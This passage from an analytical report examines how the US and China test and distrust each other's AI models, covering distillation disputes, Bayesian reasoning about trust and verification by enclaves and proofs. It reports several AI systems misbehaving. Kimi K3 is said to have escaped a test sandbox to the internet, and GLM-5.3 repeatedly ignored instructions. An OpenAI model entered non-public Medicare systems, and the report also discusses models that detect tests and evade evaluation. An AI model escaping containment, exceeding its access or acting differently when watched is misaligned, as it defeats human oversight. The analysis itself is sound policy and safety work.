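Khanna's letter states that in August, Kimi K3 escaped from an outside group's test environment and reached the open internet. The joint test had not measured this danger, because the institutes tested Kimi K3, like Mythos, only on attacks they told it to make.

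### The accusation of copying

American accusations of theft affect how both countries read these results. The accusations concern distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The method is common across the industry, but US officials say Chinese companies have used it on a large scale to copy American models illicitly, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model.

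China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July, four days after the joint test came out. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), it said the accusations lacked any evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It praised Chinese progress in front-end coding, where Kimi K3 had come first, but didn't mention hacking, where the institutes had ranked the model well behind its American rivals.

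In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and listed the American models each had allegedly copied. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called on Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and smears. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the ministry didn't address the specific allegations, and that none of the companies was publicly known to have done so either. Their silence on the specifics doesn't prove the allegations are true, since a detailed rebuttal might reveal how a company trains its models, and Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI later that month.

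Some observers also use the accusation to explain test scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could be why Kimi K3 did well at coding but badly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about it. This is plausible, but one security tester quoted by Mowshowitz thought open-weight models' weaker reasoning was the more likely reason.

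Others use the accusation of copying to explain Chinese success. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China wrote in November that Beijing was using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap with American AI. If people treat both weak and strong scores as signs of copying, the scores are not evidence of it. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as records of the fraudulent accounts that Chinese developers allegedly used to collect American models' answers.

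### The House report of November 2026

The two committees published their findings on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. In the full title of its announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to Chinese models. The investigators examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use such models. None of the three immediately responded to a request for comment, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

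In their foreword, the committees use test results to argue that the danger is growing. In September, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, then only five months old. NIST called the Z.ai model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. The committees add that anyone can strip out its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

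They also argue that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect", and there is some evidence for this. Just Security describes a test by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek's R1 model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Communist Party considers sensitive. A standard coding test would probably contain no such prompts.

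But the argument also makes it very hard for any test to clear a Chinese model, because a bad result confirms the danger while a good one may mean only that the testers missed something. The worried observer in the earlier null-result example reasoned the same way. As with the Network's joint tests, it would help if the committees stated beforehand which results would change their minds.

Chinese officials have their own reason to distrust the tests, because some Americans openly want to use them to justify restrictions. Just Security proposes that the government test Chinese models, turn the results into standards and then restrict the models that fail. It adds that, on current evidence, no Chinese model would come close to passing, and it calls for action to "degrade" China's AI developers. Proposals like this give Chinese companies little reason to help the testers.

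In *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), Chatham House argues that if the United States tightens restrictions on Chinese AI, Britain should not follow, partly because many start-ups depend on cheap open-weight models. It recommends that Britain rely on UK AISI's technical credibility instead of competing. Publishing with CAISI may put some of that credibility at risk in Beijing, because CAISI's parent department used an earlier test to announce American dominance.

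### How the Chinese side has responded

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations of copying, but there is no clear public case of it disputing the numbers in a CAISI test. Moonshot doesn't appear to have responded to the joint test of Kimi K3 either. Even if it thought its score was unfairly low, Moonshot may have seen no advantage in announcing that its model was better at hacking than people thought.

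Some Chinese publications have accepted American data but disputed the conclusion. In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Red Lines* (2026), which calls Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to US national security. In September Huxiu published a Chinese translation titled *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), or roughly "US hawks' report makes rare admission of losing ground on two fronts". The translation keeps the test scores, including DeepSeek-R1's 38.6% on a test of practical virology, compared with a human average of 22.6%. An introduction says that the text doesn't represent objective fact and that such "security threats" are used to lobby for suppressing China.

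The American think tank presented the virology score as a sign of danger, while Chinese readers could take it as success. More accurate testing would not settle that difference. But this example is only one article on a business and technology site and may not reflect what Chinese officials think.

American observers can be equally dismissive of Chinese testing. Just Security states that American developers evaluate their models rigorously and publish the results, whereas Chinese developers "do neither". That claim is about companies, but Chinese research institutes also do such work. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has published risk tests of both American and Chinese models. An American official who believed that nobody in China tests seriously would have little reason to read these results.

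Of the Chinese companies, Z.ai comes closest to having changed its conduct after an outside test. On 17 July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help with hacking. Four weeks later, Z.ai said it would withhold the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and using security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during the delay. Z.ai also published the model's score on ExploitBench, the benchmark that the British and American institutes had used a month earlier.

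The timing is consistent with Z.ai accepting the finding, but the company didn't link the delay to any government test. It may have been copying Anthropic, which had drawn a lot of attention by withholding Mythos. ExploitBench is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, so Z.ai could have chosen it regardless of the institutes' views. The company also eventually released the weights, which lets anyone remove any safeguards it had added.

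The extra two weeks did not remove the danger. In October the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model also repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

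GLM-5.2's better resistance to hijacking may be another quiet response. CAISI had publicised that weakness in DeepSeek's models nine months earlier, and other Chinese developers could have read the report and fixed their own models. But hijacking also costs paying customers money, so Z.ai had reason to work on it anyway. The joint test of Kimi K3 found a more specific fault in the safeguards, which failed to stop the model from attacking computer systems. If Moonshot's next model refuses requests for such attacks, the test may have helped persuade the company to fix the fault, whether or not it acknowledges the result.

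## What would make a rival's test result believable

Moonshot can check for itself whether Kimi K3 will attack a computer network, so it can learn from the British and American test without trusting either government. Officials who hear about a model they can't examine also have to decide whether to believe the people reporting the result.

### How distrust weakens a good test

Suppose an American institute tells Chinese officials that it has found a dangerous capability in a model. Its test comes back positive 90% of the time when the capability is present and 10% of the time when it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 10, or 9. An official who had put the chance that the model has the capability at 10%, and who fully trusts the institute, should now put it at 50%.

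But suppose the official sees only a 20% chance that the institute reports honestly, and otherwise expects it to report danger whatever it found. The chance of hearing an alarm is then

if the model is dangerous: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.98

if the model is harmless: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.98 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.2, so the official's estimate rises only from 10% to about 12%. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of trust.

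| Chance that the sender reports honestly | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Estimate that started at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 50% |
| 90% | 4.8 | 35% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 16% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 12% |

Even a 10% suspicion nearly halves the ratio. A better test hardly helps, because at 20% trust even an infallible one would have a ratio of only 1.25. Repeating the test doesn't help either. If the institute ran ten independent tests of the same model and reported danger every time, the ratio at 20% trust would be about 1.1, slightly lower than for a single alarm. An honest institute would probably have missed the danger at least once, so ten alarms in a row are a little suspicious.

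A government that wants to convince a rival should therefore spend less on accuracy and more on being believed, or on making belief unnecessary.

### Tests the other side can repeat

Someone who can rerun a test doesn't need to trust whoever ran it first. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, so a Chinese laboratory can run the public ExploitBench tests on the same model.

Repeating a test works best for open-weight models, and the strongest American models are closed. The US government can download and examine a leading Chinese model, but the Chinese government can't do the same with a closed American model such as Mythos. A rule that governments should believe only repeatable results would therefore expose Chinese models to more scrutiny than American ones. Publishing the test questions also lets developers train their models on them. A company that releases a model's weights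 for outside testing can't take them back if the test reveals a serious danger.

### Findings that embarrass the sender

The official in the example expects a dishonest institute to always report danger. If the institute reports that a Chinese model is harmless, the official can conclude that it is being honest this time. The official should then give the report full weight, a likelihood ratio of 1/9, despite starting with only 20% trust in the institute. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models is a mild example of such a report.

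Bad news about one's own models is convincing for the same reason. OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during an internal exercise in June 2026. It also said it had no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The admission is easier to believe than the reassurance because OpenAI would have wanted to give the reassurance whether or not it was true.

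Such candour can bring lawsuits and lose customers, and rivals will quote it. Governments have offered little of it, and CAISI keeps most of its results on American models private. A government is more persuasive when it admits that its own country's model has weak safeguards than when it announces that the model is very good at hacking, because the announcement is partly a boast and may be meant to frighten rivals.

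### Tests designed together

Rivals could agree on the questions, how to mark the answers and what each result would mean before either side runs the test. Neither could then complain that the other had chosen a test to get the answer it wanted. Singapore and South Korea worked this way in their 2026 test of data leaks, so when their scores for one agent differed, they could look for the cause in their software.

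The United States and China have announced no joint test. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested a smaller step, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He proposed technical exchanges on how to evaluate loss-of-control risks and how to test models that may behave differently once they recognise a test. He also asked how to build sandboxes (sealed test environments) that really contain a model.

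Sandboxes look like the easiest of these subjects to start with, because a country loses little if its rival becomes better at containing AI. Methods for catching deceptive models are more sensitive, because explaining them shows the rival's developers what a model must do to pass and which tricks the tester can't yet detect.

### A third country as host or referee

Singapore already hosts some of this work. In 2025 it brought together researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, who wrote the Singapore Consensus on research priorities. In 2026 Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, ran a test developed by Anthropic on Chinese models. These examples show that a small country can bring American and Chinese researchers and methods together, although in neither case did a government referee a dispute between the two powers.

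A referee helps only as much as the more suspicious side trusts it. If Beijing saw a 60% chance that Singapore would report honestly and a 40% chance that it would raise an alarm whatever it found, the likelihood ratio in the example would be about 2, which is better than 1.2 but far below 9. Singapore belongs to the Network, which doesn't include China. Britain has a stronger testing institute than Singapore, but it published its test of Kimi K3 jointly with the Americans.

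A referee also needs access to the models. For a time, the Trump administration reportedly asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI, so even a close ally can't count on access. Developers would also worry that a third country's staff or computers might leak their secrets.

### Proof of what the tester ran

A developer can use cryptography to prove a model's test result without revealing its weights. The developer first publishes a digital fingerprint that identifies the weights. After the test, the developer publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify mathematically that the model with that fingerprint got the stated score.

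Daniel Kang and colleagues built such a system, ZkAudit, in 2024 and demonstrated it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are tiny compared with a leading language model. The main drawback is the computing needed to produce the proof, which rises steeply with the size of the model.

A cheaper option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that hides its contents even from the computer's owner and signs a record of what it ran. The developer puts in the model, the tester puts in the questions, and both receive only the score. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, has piloted the approach with Anthropic and UK AISI.

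Rival states would have the most trouble trusting the chip. Nvidia, an American company, makes most of the chips that could do this job, and Chinese officials might suspect a back door in them. American officials would have the same doubt about a Chinese chip. Washington is also restricting China's access to advanced chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of those it could still buy because it wanted to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

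Neither technique shows that the testers tried hard, or that the model didn't recognise the test. A developer could also submit a harmless model and hide the dangerous one. To rule that out, inspectors would have to check that the fingerprint matched the model the developer was using, which would mean letting a rival into the data centre or trusting a third party to do the check.

### When the evidence is also the weapon

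The most convincing proof that a model can write a new cyberattack is a working attack, but anyone who receives it can then use it. ExploitBench is safer because it uses flaws that are already known, but this also makes its results easier to doubt, because the model may have read about those flaws during training.

For software, a tester can partly solve this problem by publishing a fingerprint of the attack code at once and the code itself after the flaw is fixed. The rival can then confirm that the tester had the code when it published the fingerprint. This wouldn't work in biology, because no one can fix the human body's vulnerabilities quickly enough to make publishing the details safe. Governments would have to share scores without the underlying answers, or let a few cleared experts from the other side read the answers in a closed room.

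A demonstration can also make the capability more attractive. The NSA quickly began using Mythos, and an official in Beijing who became convinced that such a model was dangerous might well decide that China needed one.

Some Americans openly value talks with China as a source of intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, who said that talking lets the United States see where Chinese AI is going, and that a country which shuts itself out can't understand its rival's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Chinese officials who read that have a good reason to share as little evidence as possible in the talks.

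### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but by July they had announced few details. They had held one earlier round under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that there would be no such talks if China were ahead in AI. He wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and spread them around the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Beijing is unlikely to see that as an offer to design anything jointly.

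The first exchange was in New York on 20 September, as part of trade talks between Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on the AI discussion. Four days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. Neither account mentions testers or scientists.

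Xi then visited Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but the two governments published matching summaries of their decisions. They would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and China promised it "in November". The American text uses Trump's term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI".

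The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It also reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". China's public summary didn't mention testing.

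### The November round

As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place. On 17 November they had still not given a date. Trump and Xi met two days later on the sidelines of a regional summit in Shenzhen, with Trump opposing global AI rules and Xi favouring cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly "What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the round as due that month.

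The round may have happened without being announced. The public learned of the September exchange from a sentence or two about trade talks, and officials might count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the next round.

Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in that conversation that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This goes further than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But it is a promise about how armed forces will behave, and neither side has to accept the other's evidence about any model to make it.

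Experts at the Brookings event in October hoped for two modest results from November: a regular, structured dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents. Neither government has publicly shown that either is working. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Warnings or test results

Nothing that the two governments have announced commits either of them to share a test result.

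| Arrangement or proposal | What the two sides would share | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Views on risks and benefits | Agreed in September |
| Incident channel | Warnings about serious incidents | Agreed in September |
| Bessent's plan for the dialogue | Ways of testing models before release | An American expectation |
| "Selective sharing", from Kyle Chan of Brookings | Limited information about incidents, some of it already public | An outside proposal |

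Bessent's plan comes closest to making a rival's test result believable, but it covers methods, not findings. Abiri points out that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

Warnings can still be good evidence. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models, and a government usually embarrasses itself by admitting it has lost control of a model. The exception is an incident that looks like an attack. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company, Beijing would say the agent had acted on its own whether or not it had ordered the attack, so the message would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A warning that arrived before the Americans had noticed the break-in would be much more convincing, because an attacker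 would rather stay hidden.

Speed matters, and so does knowing what to report. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the alert channel, what counts as a serious incident or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong model for now. Lewis thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data to negotiate it, and he preferred to start with standards and guidelines. Shared test results could supply some of the missing data, but governments that see the risks so differently have little reason to share them.

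### Scientists who meet without their governments

American and Chinese scientists have agreed to more in writing than their governments have. Their best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Bengio and Stuart Russell helped convene them with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University.

In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they asked for research into how states could verify safety claims made by developers and possibly by other states, which is the problem the techniques above are meant to solve. Scientists from both countries signed the request.

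According to the organisers, the scientists presented the Beijing statement to senior Chinese officials the next day and got an enthusiastic reception. The organisers had an interest in saying so, and the officials may only have been polite. Some participants also have more direct access to government. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who took part in Beijing, heads a committee of experts that advises the Chinese government on AI governance.

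It is harder to show that officials changed their minds. According to a Caixin headline, Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should make sure AI always stays under human control. The scientists could have written the same sentence, but the Chinese government probably didn't get it from them. It had used nearly the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the month the dialogues began.

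Other meetings have been more private. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, and that officials in Washington, London and Beijing knew about the meetings. Secrecy lets people speak more freely, but outsiders cannot tell what either side learned.

Chan argued at Brookings that an official dialogue matters even if it starts small, because it shows Chinese participants that their leaders approve. Without that approval, American and Chinese scientists could probably agree on a joint test, but they couldn't run it on each other's unreleased models.
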